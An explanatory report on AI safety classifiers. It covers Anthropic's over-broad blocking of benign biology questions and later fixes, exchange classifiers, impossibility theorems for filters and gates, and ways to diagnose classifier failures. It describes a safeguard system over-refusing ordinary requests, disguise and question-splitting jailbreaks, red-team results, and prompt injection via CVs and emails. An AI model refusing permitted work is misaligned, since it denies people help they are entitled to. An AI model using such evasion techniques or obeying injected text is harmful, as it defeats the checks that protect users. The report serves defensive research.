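Anthropic's handling of biology questions to Claude Fable 5 shows both errors that the text could settle and errors that it could not. Anthropic's pre-release assessments indicated that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and showed that it could give malicious users capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

In the same field, dangerous and beneficial work often look alike. Besides live vaccines, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

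Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It describes a range of requests, from clearly harmful through dual-use (useful for good and for harm) to very likely benign and clearly benign. The classifier is meant to block the first two groups and, as a safety margin, the very likely benign requests closest to them. At launch the margin was so wide that it included requests that were almost certainly harmless.

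A blocked user still got an answer from a weaker model, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and, for biology, Opus 5 by August. This makes each false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as refusing a legitimate user outright, the best threshold is 5%. If the user instead gets an answer from the weaker model, and that is only a fifth as bad for them as a refusal, the best threshold drops to about 1%.

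Users noticed the margin at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was rerouted to a weaker model the day after the launch, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when it emerged that the system rerouted questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The harshest comments that Understanding AI quotes concerned a separate plan to silently degrade answers for people who seemed to be building rival models. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within days and now tells those users when it switches them to another model.

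Dianne Penn of Anthropic conceded at the time that the system might block some benign requests at first and said the company was working on improvements (Fortune, 2026).

### What the August rewrite removed

The improvements for biology came on August 7, with the classifier that Anthropic had retrained on rewritten rules. Experts inside and outside the company had commented on the changes. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model dropped by 85%.

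Most of the requests that came back could be judged from their words alone. For example, a reader can tell that someone asking what a high potassium reading means is not hiding a weapons project, without knowing who they are. These errors came from the old rules, which classed such questions as ones to block, and not from missing information. More examples labelled under those rules would have taught the classifier to block the questions more reliably. The team had to change the labels before new data could help.

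It is harder to say how much the classifier improved, because an operator can always block fewer requests by raising the threshold, which causes more misses. Anthropic illustrates the update with a boundary that has moved towards the dangerous side, and says the classifier also distinguishes more finely between benign and dual-use questions. It checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but published no miss rate from before or after the update. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better classification and how much from a higher threshold.

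Anthropic stopped relying on the classifier for the requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design that stayed blocked, and began to build a way to check users.

The company defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of what it should catch, which makes the remaining errors easy to overlook. Professional virology is inside that scope, so a classifier that blocks a legitimate vaccine researcher has applied its rules correctly. A classifier can tell from the text whether a message falls under a rule such as "block all professional virology", so it could follow the rule perfectly and still block all 990 legitimate senders in the earlier example. Defining the label by subject removes the irreducible error from the classifier's score, but the policy still blocks legitimate users.

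### Changes since August

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, reports that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The 85% in the August post was for biology-related fallbacks in general. Questions about life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models.

The same release shows how a change of policy can look like a better classifier. Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool, now intervene about 60% less per session. Part of the drop came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, an activity the company had previously restricted.

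Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In early testing, the system blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than it did with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks of all kinds fell by about 55%, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the August and November cuts applied to the same stream of requests, biology blocks would now be at 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6), but this is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different tests.

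Most biology research tasks stayed blocked throughout. This fits the view that judging such requests requires knowledge of the user, but it doesn't prove it, because Anthropic chose to keep them blocked. Anthropic did not report trying to tell legitimate researchers from malicious ones by their wording alone. The argument that this would fail rests on examples like the vaccine and the snake venom, and on attackers' ability to copy the way researchers write.

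### Access for people the company has checked

Anthropic offers professionals a second product, Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable and differs only in its safeguards. Fable is open to everyone. Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology and the Cyber Verification Program for security work.

Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme by September, in partnership with the US government. It had expanded both programmes by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Members get safeguards designed for professional research, and the other safeguards stay in place.

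Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same model, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. Fable sent the tasks that triggered its classifiers to an Opus model, which probably explains much of the gap.

OpenAI has built a similar programme for biology. Applicants have to show a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization and a research purpose that fits that organization's mission. OpenAI says this helps it distinguish credible users from people without a legitimate scientific need. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme is for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so it leaves out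 a student or an amateur with an honest question, who would be among the 90 in the earlier example.

The same reasoning applies in cybersecurity. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. One of them, "high-risk dual use", covers work such as penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its own systems. An authorized tester and a criminal may type the same commands. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and that it expected to block these tasks until it could limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. It has since divided its cyber programme into three levels of access, and smaller customers can apply for only one of them, according to Anthropic's support pages.

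Knowing who the user is does not always determine the right label. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. The right label for a request therefore depends on what those models can do at the time, which cannot be learned from the text or the user's identity. The label can change when a competitor releases a better model.

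Anthropic illustrates the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but the same output today gives them nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier trained on the old labels would need new labels for the same texts.

### A classifier that never reads the request

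Sometimes the system already has the missing information, but its design keeps the classifier from receiving it. In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the classifier that checked the answer did not receive the request.

An attacker can have the model rename dangerous chemicals as food ingredients, so that its answer could also have come from a conversation about cooking. If a classifier reads only the answer, more training on answers cannot teach it to tell the two cases apart, because the same text needs a different label in each.

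The exchange classifier that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced in January 2026 removes this blind spot by reading each new part of the answer together with the request.

The attacks that the exchange classifier was built to stop succeeded for different reasons. When an attacker scatters a question across the functions of a program, the request still contains every piece, so the old input classifier missed the attack because of its design or features. The exchange classifier helps because the model, while answering, often reassembles the question openly, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a reader can decode many common encodings from the answer alone, so a better output classifier could catch those.

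Red-teamers tested both systems by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at a little under half the rate for the older pair. The worst attacks drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Red-teamers found four of these attacks against the older pair, which they said took 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

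The comparison rests on only 15 serious vulnerabilities across both systems, two of them in the exchange classifier. If the systems had been equally strong, chance would have given the exchange classifier two or fewer about one time in four. A later system that also reads whole exchanges had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier, which makes luck a weaker explanation. That system is not an exact replication, because it used newer models and its red-teamers worked with different questions and a different reward scheme. The older pair and the exchange classifier also protected different Claude models. The researchers think this matters little, because earlier work found that the classifier's strength largely determines the strength of the whole system.

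The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, mainly because a larger model now reads the answers. Rereading the request adds little because the system reuses the computation it has already done on it. The researchers later cut the cost by having a cheaper classifier screen all traffic first.

Disguises also hurt attackers by making the model less accurate. Without a disguise, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two disguises of this kind. The gap between the two disguises suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find one that reduces accuracy less.

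Even a classifier that reads whole exchanges misses harm that someone spreads over several conversations, each innocent by itself.

### Labels that depend on intent

The people who assign the labels may also lack the needed information. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of hate speech and cyberbullying on social media, argues that most platforms' rules depend on the speaker's intent, while their detection systems process only the text. The review finds that human readers struggle to infer intent from text, and that current models cannot reliably infer it from short posts, particularly without context.

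In the review's example, ToxicBERT, a classifier for toxic language, flags a joking threat to kill someone who leaves the dishes unwashed once more. A better model should probably avoid this error, since most people would recognize a joke between housemates. Posts that either a friend or a stalker could write are harder to classify. Intent also matters under Instagram's rules, which may allow a hateful post if the person shares it to challenge it or raise awareness, and which ask such users to make their intent clear. If someone shares the post without comment, both the classifier and the annotator have to guess the intent.

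Annotators usually see a short text and choose between a few labels, such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". The dataset records their best guess about the speaker's state of mind as if it were a fact about the words. A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate the guesses, and more data collected the same way only makes it better at imitating them.

Some moderation rules avoid the problem by judging a post's observable harm rather than its author's intent. Anthropic's subject-based rules for biology do something similar. Both avoid classifier errors about intent, but they burden people by treating them alike whatever their intentions.

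### When annotators disagree

Annotators who see the same text often choose different labels, which limits the score any classifier can reach. Suppose five people label each of 1,000 comments, agreeing on 700 and splitting three to two on the other 300. A classifier that always matches the majority scores 100% against the majority labels, but it agrees with only three of the five people on each disputed comment. Its average agreement with individual annotators is therefore (700 + 0.6 × 300)/1,000, or 88%. If the team tests the classifier against one annotator's label per comment, no training can be expected to raise the score above 88%.

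The majority label on a disputed comment can change with the panel of annotators. If each annotator has a 60% chance of calling the comment harmful, the majority of a new panel of five would call it not harmful about 32% of the time. The ideal classifier would score about 90% against the new panel's labels.

Annotators disagree partly because of noise, since people sometimes contradict themselves when they see the same comment twice. They also hold stable, differing views about what counts as harmful. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how often annotators contradict themselves, removed that noise, and compared a classifier's verdicts with each annotator's stable opinion. For toxic comment detection, the AUC fell from 0.95 by the usual measure to 0.73, so the usual measure had overstated how well the classifier matched people's opinions.

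In the later *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's own answer and let the operator choose whose answers should count. People who tried the method picked panels that changed 14% of the verdicts. The method uses the annotator's identity as an input, so a verdict that looks random when the model predicts whether "people" find a comment harmful may be fairly predictable when it predicts whether specific people do.

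A company that screens requests for dangerous knowledge may have a simpler remedy, because it writes the policy and can decide the disputed cases. The August rewrite of the biology rules settled a large group of everyday questions. Clearer rules do not help when annotators understand the policy but lack a fact they need about the sender.

### How much more context can settle

Critics of this view reply that teams call errors irreducible too early. Irreducible error depends on what the classifier reads, so it can shrink when the team adds useful information. In theory, added information can never increase it, because the best possible classifier can ignore the addition. The coded recipe was undecidable from the output alone, but became decidable without new training once the classifier could also read the request.

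The review of abuse detection supports the reply for social media. It finds that contextual features can substantially improve detection, and it recommends giving annotators the surrounding conversation, the user's history and the norms of the platform. This context can resolve some disagreements between annotators, but it can also create new ones, since people with different backgrounds read the same history differently. The review warns that more context may therefore lower agreement, and that it may also tire annotators and intrude on users' privacy.

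It also suggests asking people about their purpose before they post. This may work better on social media than in biology. Many users who post something cruel in anger are not trying to deceive anyone, and a question may make them reconsider. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will say that the work is for a vaccine.

The theory also assumes a perfect classifier. A real one can get worse when it receives more text, as the guard models did when a harmful passage was inside a long document. A user's whole history might contain the one message that explains a request, along with thousands of others that make that message harder to pick out.

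Companies also have to collect and keep the context. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying it would help detect new attacks and reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, which called the condition potentially controversial. Paying users of earlier models could opt out of retention, and regulated industries need that option. Anthropic has since developed a system that runs its automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage.

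For biology and security work, a verified identity and a record of past use probably settle more cases than anything a person could write in a request. They do not settle every case, because a credentialed scientist can mean harm and someone can steal a verified account. The one attacker the check cleared in the earlier example may be such a case. Mythos users are therefore still monitored after they pass the check. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring as the default condition of access.

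## The view that no outside filter can be complete

Some researchers argue that a classifier outside the model, which they call a filter, guard or gate, will always make some mistakes, even with plenty of examples, a suitable design, good features and the context it needs. Most of their arguments are mathematical, and each theorem holds only under particular assumptions about the classifier, the model or the rule the classifier enforces.

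### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. Attackers can write harmful prompts for these models that such a filter cannot tell from innocent ones. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

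The assumption about speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and developers would then have to make the filter safe too. Ball and colleagues also proved a version for output filters. It covers filters that run longer than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard to judge. They conclude that developers cannot make an AI system safe by putting its intelligence in one program and its judgment in another.

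The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any deployed model is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

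The conclusion also goes further than the theorems. Companies already combine filters with models trained to refuse, so the filter is not the only safeguard. Activation probes reuse the model's computation by reading its internal activations, so a theorem about fast filters that see only the prompt does not directly cover them.

### Rules that no program can check

A guard is exact if it blocks every output that a rule forbids and passes every output that the rule permits. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when some program can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

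A guard can always check an output against a list of banned phrases, but it cannot always tell whether a program would delete a user's files. A program might run a long calculation and delete the files only when the calculation ends. A guard that could always predict the deletion could also determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For such a rule, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that catches everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

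A larger guard has the same limit, but the limit can disappear under narrower conditions. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle, although it may require an infeasible amount of computation. The limit also disappears if every program the model writes must finish within a known number of steps, because the guard can run the program and check what it does.

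Some impossibility theorems barely apply to ordinary classifiers. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defense that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones, so such a defense must also leave some prompts exactly on the border unchanged. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that only blocks prompts.

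### Classifying and verifying over an endless run

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that keeps changing its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

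1. The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite. The system then has a real chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
2. The sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … grows without limit. The system then never stops improving.

A gate meets only the first condition if it rejects everything and only the second if it accepts everything. Any constant error rate above zero fails the first condition, because even one in a billion adds up to infinity over an endless run. The gate therefore has to keep getting stricter.

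If some safe changes look like unsafe ones to the classifier, a stricter threshold rejects both. Scrivens uses a standard inequality, t ≤ C × δ^β, where β is below 1 and C depends on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap. As δ shrinks towards zero, t must shrink too.

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate lowers δₙ as 1/n²:

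| Step | Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposed change were safe, this gate would accept only about five of them, however long it ran. The theorem covers any δₙ that falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1. It does not cover some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), and an ideal classifier might meet both conditions with them.

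Scrivens contrasts classifying with verifying, in which the gate accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. Suppose a robot's controller never brings the robot closer than a distance m to an obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by x moves the robot by at most L × x. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, as in one of the experiments, the limit is 0.0073. A gate that only checks whether the change is below this limit never accepts an unsafe one, provided that L is right. Once the system reaches the limit, the gate repeats the full safety check and starts again from the new parameters.

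### What the small experiments tested

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier configurations on changes to a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Three were gates built for the task, and the other 15 were standard classifiers, each trained on 1,000 labelled changes. All 18 failed the two conditions. One neural network classifier fitted its training examples perfectly but still accepted more than 50 unsafe changes in testing.

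These failures add little to the proof, because any classifier with a fixed error rate above zero fails the first condition, even one that errs once in a billion times.

The experiments also do not show that overlap caused the errors. The simulator's safety check always gives the same result for the same 240 parameters, so safe and unsafe settings do not overlap for a classifier that receives all of them, as at least 12 of the 18 configurations did. A network that is perfect on 1,000 training examples and poor on new ones usually has too few examples, in which case more data would help. Scrivens did not try larger training sets.

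The limit depends on how well the classifier separates safe changes from unsafe ones. Scrivens calculates that over a million steps with a total risk (the sum of the δₙ) of 1, a classifier with a separation of one standard deviation accepts at most about 87 safe changes. By the same formula, one with a separation of five standard deviations could accept about 60% of safe changes. Better data, design or features could increase the separation. Scrivens tested separations only up to two standard deviations, where the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones.

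The comparison with verification is also uneven. The verifier accepted all 500 changes in one run, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million of the larger changes.

Verification also needs a definition of "safe" that a program can check. Scrivens applied the method to the training of the language model Qwen2.5-7B and defined "safe" as passing a list of test prompts. With 10 prompts, the model passed all 42 full checks. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 and was no longer safe at the end.

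The experiments therefore only weakly support a general claim about classifiers, and they provide no evidence about classifiers that read text. The theorem is sound within its assumptions, but most companies do not need a filter to meet both conditions forever.

### What a gate can guarantee while an agent works

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied gates that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email or moving money, before it happens. A gate that can look up the relevant facts without error can enforce some rules perfectly, with no violations and no needless blocks. Ray proved that these are the rules whose violations show up at a definite step and for which the gate can keep track of the information it needs. Examples include a daily spending cap and a ban on sending messages after the user has withdrawn permission.

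The gate cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation could arrive, and it cannot reverse the payment afterward.

Amer and colleagues reach a similar result. No program can always determine from another program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor that sees every action can stop the deletion when the program attempts it. Both results are reasons to check actions with ordinary code where the rule can be checked that way.

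Many rules require judgment, such as a ban on emailing private information to strangers. For these, Ray uses a classical result in statistics to find the lowest false positive rate that any decision rule or combination of classifiers could achieve at each false negative rate, using only the information the gate receives. The resulting curve shows the irreducible error that earlier sections described as a single number.

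Ray also tested 23 models as judges on AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, setting each threshold to guarantee a chosen false negative rate. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 violations for that target and each half of the data had only 17 or 18. More labels would remove this problem. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B still blocked 78% of the harmless items.

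Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flagged 85% of the violations in a hand-labelled set of 60 agent actions, with a false positive rate of 9%. But on AgentDojo it flagged 54% of the injected instructions, with a false positive rate of 10%. The samples are small, with 35 injected instructions in AgentDojo. Meta trained the guard to recognize harmful content, and an injected instruction to forward an email may contain none. Several other judges did better on the same items, so Llama Guard had not reached the theoretical limit. Training on injected instructions might well help.

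### Instructions and data in the same prompt

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model is reading for another purpose. For example, a job applicant could hide text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never fully prevent such attacks.

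Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Developers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives the developer's text and the attacker's text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Training a model to ignore instructions in data, or marking which parts are data, makes attacks harder but doesn't create a firm boundary between instructions and data.

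This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. David C says only that full prevention may never be achieved. A different kind of model might keep instructions and data separate.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even this would not be enough, because agents often need to act on what they read. If an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, the agent should pay it only if that is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will ignore real approvals. They found that two of Meta's injection classifiers scored close to chance at distinguishing emails that claimed the user's authorization from similar emails that did not. A classifier trained on such emails could probably learn to spot the claim, because it is in the text. But no amount of training on emails can teach a classifier whether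 the claim is true, because the emails don't contain that information.

### Which limits a larger classifier moves

Another of Ray's experiments separates the effect of a judge model's size from the effect of the information it receives. It used 123 pairs of agent actions. The action and the instruction were identical within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than 50% at picking the unauthorized version, whatever its size, because the actions were identical. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still scored 50%, but one with 3 billion scored 56.1% and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%.

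The theoretical limits differ in the same way:

| Limit | Effect of a larger classifier | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that fast filters cannot recognize (Ball and colleagues) | Escapes the main theorem if it runs about as long as the model | Reading the model's internals |
| Rules that no program can decide (Amer and colleagues) | None | A narrower rule, shorter outputs or checks on actions |
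| Endless decisions about overlapping cases (Scrivens) | Allows more safe changes if it separates the cases better | A finite run or a proof of safety |
| The best trade-off for given information (Ray) | Brings the classifier closer to the curve | More information, which moves the curve |
| Instructions mixed with data (David C) | Catches more attacks, but the protected model stays vulnerable | A different kind of model |

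Most failures in the earlier sections are unrelated to these limits. Many come from too little data or an unsuitable design, and a team that blames them on an impossibility theorem may give up on problems it could fix.

### Useful without being complete

Amer and colleagues show that their theorem that every guard makes some mistakes sets no minimum on the average error. For any steady stream of outputs, a guard could pass only the outputs on a long list of permitted ones. It would never pass a forbidden output, and with a long enough list it would almost never block a permitted one. No program can produce such lists for every rule, but the example shows that a guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still have an average error close to zero.

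A low average error rate is less reassuring when attackers choose the inputs. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however well the filter does on ordinary traffic.

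A filter can reduce this loss by lowering σ or by making attacks take so much effort that fewer people try them. The worst attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier took red-teamers much longer than the worst attacks on the older pair. An attack that gets past a filter must still work on the model. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, counts only whether an attack evades the detector, so its evasion rates do not measure how often the model then obeys.

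Ray measured the benefits and drawbacks of an incomplete gate by running an agent through 949 tasks. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a gate based on a 3-billion-parameter model, only 4 did, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate based on a larger model blocked 12% of actions and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a partial repeat of the experiment, a few attacks succeeded only when the strict gate was running, apparently because blocking one action led the agent to try another.

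Whether a filter is good enough depends on how much harm a single miss can cause. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for AI systems state a tolerated error rate for a given use and kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce some kind of output. David C advises developers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

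## How to tell which kind of failure it is

An error log shows that a classifier missed a request, but not why. To find the cause, a team can change one thing, such as the training examples, the design or the context, keep the rest the same and measure the failure again. Researchers developed several of the six tests below on models that compare sentences or answer questions, and few researchers have applied them to safety classifiers.

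### Train on a small dose of the failure

The quickest test is to train the classifier a little further on its own failures. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compare this to a vaccination and proceed in four steps:

1. Collect examples of the failure and split them into a small training part and a test part.
2. Score the existing model on the test part and on its original test set. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
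3. Continue training on a few of the failing examples, then repeat with larger doses, up to 1,000.
4. Score the model on both test sets again after each dose.

They tried this on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had already built sets of trick sentences on which such models did badly.

Some of the tricks stopped working after very little extra training. One set adds the words "and true is true" to the second sentence, and another adds "and false is not true", neither of which changes the right answer. ESIM, one of the two models, closed more than 90% of the gap on both sets after 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data, and its score on the original test set stayed high. A safety team that got this result would have a data-limited failure.

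Further training hardly changed either score on misspelled words or on sentences padded to an unusual length. Liu and colleagues read this as a weakness of the model. They gave ESIM a component that processes words letter by letter, but this did not help with misspellings. The evidence on padding is weaker because ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points to begin with.

A third pattern appeared in numerical reasoning, where the models had to work out, for example, that 350 pounds of cement is less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other model with 750 examples, but both became substantially worse at the original task.

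The models had probably not learned arithmetic from so few examples. Three simple rules label 82% of this set correctly. For instance, when the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the right answer is "neutral" 95% of the time. A model that learns such rules does well on the set but misapplies them to ordinary sentences.

Any set of failures that people build by a fixed recipe can contain an artefact that lets a model improve without learning the intended skill. In a well-known set of reading-comprehension questions, a misleading sentence always comes at the end of the passage, so a model can improve by ignoring the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, made a second version of the set with the sentences in random order, so that ignoring the last one no longer works. A safety team can make a similar second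 version of its own set by moving the harmful passage or rewriting the jailbreak template.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the test is uninformative if nearly all the failing examples have the same label. A safety team's collection of misses is the extreme case, because every item in it is harmful. Training on the misses alone teaches the classifier to flag more of everything, much like lowering the threshold. The team should add a similar number of harmless examples that resemble the misses, and compare miss rates before and after training at the same false positive rate.

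An experiment in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) shows why the team needs to retest on examples that are new in every respect. Their model checks statements against a table of facts. They edited the statements, often so that the right answer changed, and trained the model further on 100 of the edited ones. On edited statements whose answer had changed, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 79.3% for tables from the training set, but only from 51.5% to 57.9% for tables from the test set. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. Training on three times as many edited statements made little difference.

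### Measure a learning curve

A larger dose might work where a small one fails, and a learning curve gives an estimate of how much more the team could gain. *The Shape of Learning Curves* recommends training on sizes that grow by a constant factor, repeating each size with different random samples and averaging the results. The team should also retune the training settings at every size, because the best settings depend on the amount of data. It then fits a formula with a floor:

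error(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, c is the error floor, and a and b set how far and how fast the error falls. If the training set grows by the same factor at each step, you can solve for c by hand from three points. Let d₁ be the fall in error from the smallest size to the middle one, d₂ the fall from the middle one to the largest, and r = d₂/d₁. Adding data beyond the largest size can reduce the error by at most d₂ × r/(1 − r).

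For classifier B in the two-curve example, the errors at 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 examples were 12%, 10% and 9%. The error fell by 2 points (d₁) and then by 1 point (d₂), so r is 0.5. The remaining gain is therefore 1 point, which gives the correct floor of 8%. The same calculation for classifier A gives a floor of zero.

The estimate of the floor is very sensitive to measurement noise. If the middle error is measured as 10.3% instead of 10%, the estimated floor drops to 4.8%. If it is measured as 9.7%, the floor rises to 8.7%. With a test set of 2,000 requests, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so shifts of 0.3 points are routine. The team should repeat the whole fit on resampled data and report the range of floors it gets.

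The estimated floor also depends on the formula. An exponential curve passes through the same three points for classifier B but has a floor of about 9%. The review describes a comparison on 121 datasets in which an exponential with a floor fitted best on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13, although other studies favour the power law. A sensible check is to leave out the largest size, fit each formula to the rest and see which best predicts the omitted point.

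Extrapolation from small samples can work. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to the performance of chest X-ray classifiers and found that the steepness of the curve at about 50 training examples correlated strongly with where performance eventually settled. This correlation across many tasks helps rank them, but it doesn't precisely predict where performance will settle on any one task.

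Some learning curves do not have a simple shape. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, and about 14% of the curves departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some rose to a peak before falling again, and some got worse with more data and never recovered. These irregular curves made up 5.3% of the curves for logistic regression, the method behind many probes, and 27.9% for small neural networks. Formulas fitted them worse than the other curves. The datasets were tables of numbers and categories, so the rates for text classifiers may differ.

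A flat stretch in a learning curve can also end abruptly. In the review's example, which has 100 features, only one of them informative, a simple classifier's error drops suddenly at about 100 training examples. A team that stopped at 90 would have wrongly concluded that more data could not reduce the error.

### Change the design and keep the data

In this test, the team trains two or more designs on the same examples and compares how often each one shows the failure. The clearest example for a safety classifier is in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which studied how ordinary typing errors affect a probe for malicious prompts. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the user's message. It caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but 85.4% after the researchers added about three typing errors to each message, mostly near the end.

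The errors hardly changed what the messages meant. Another language model compared answers to clean and misspelled prompts and judged that the answering model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of cases. So the information was still there, and the researchers tried three remedies:

| Change | Points lost to typing errors |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| A small neural network in place of the weighted sum, at the same token | 12.5 |
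| The same probe, trained on messages with random typing errors | 3.7 |
| The same probe, reading at the end of a fixed 30-token text added after the message | 0.6 |

A more powerful classifier did not help because the problem was where the probe read the activations. A typo rotates the activations at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but less than 15% of that effect remains about ten tokens later. Reading the activations after a short added text avoids most of the effect.

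Adding misspelled training data removed about 70% of the loss in this case, and changing the design removed 95%. The failure was therefore partly data-limited, but the design change was still the better repair. David and colleagues tried only one recipe for the misspelled data, so a different recipe might leave less than the 3.7 points of loss that theirs did.

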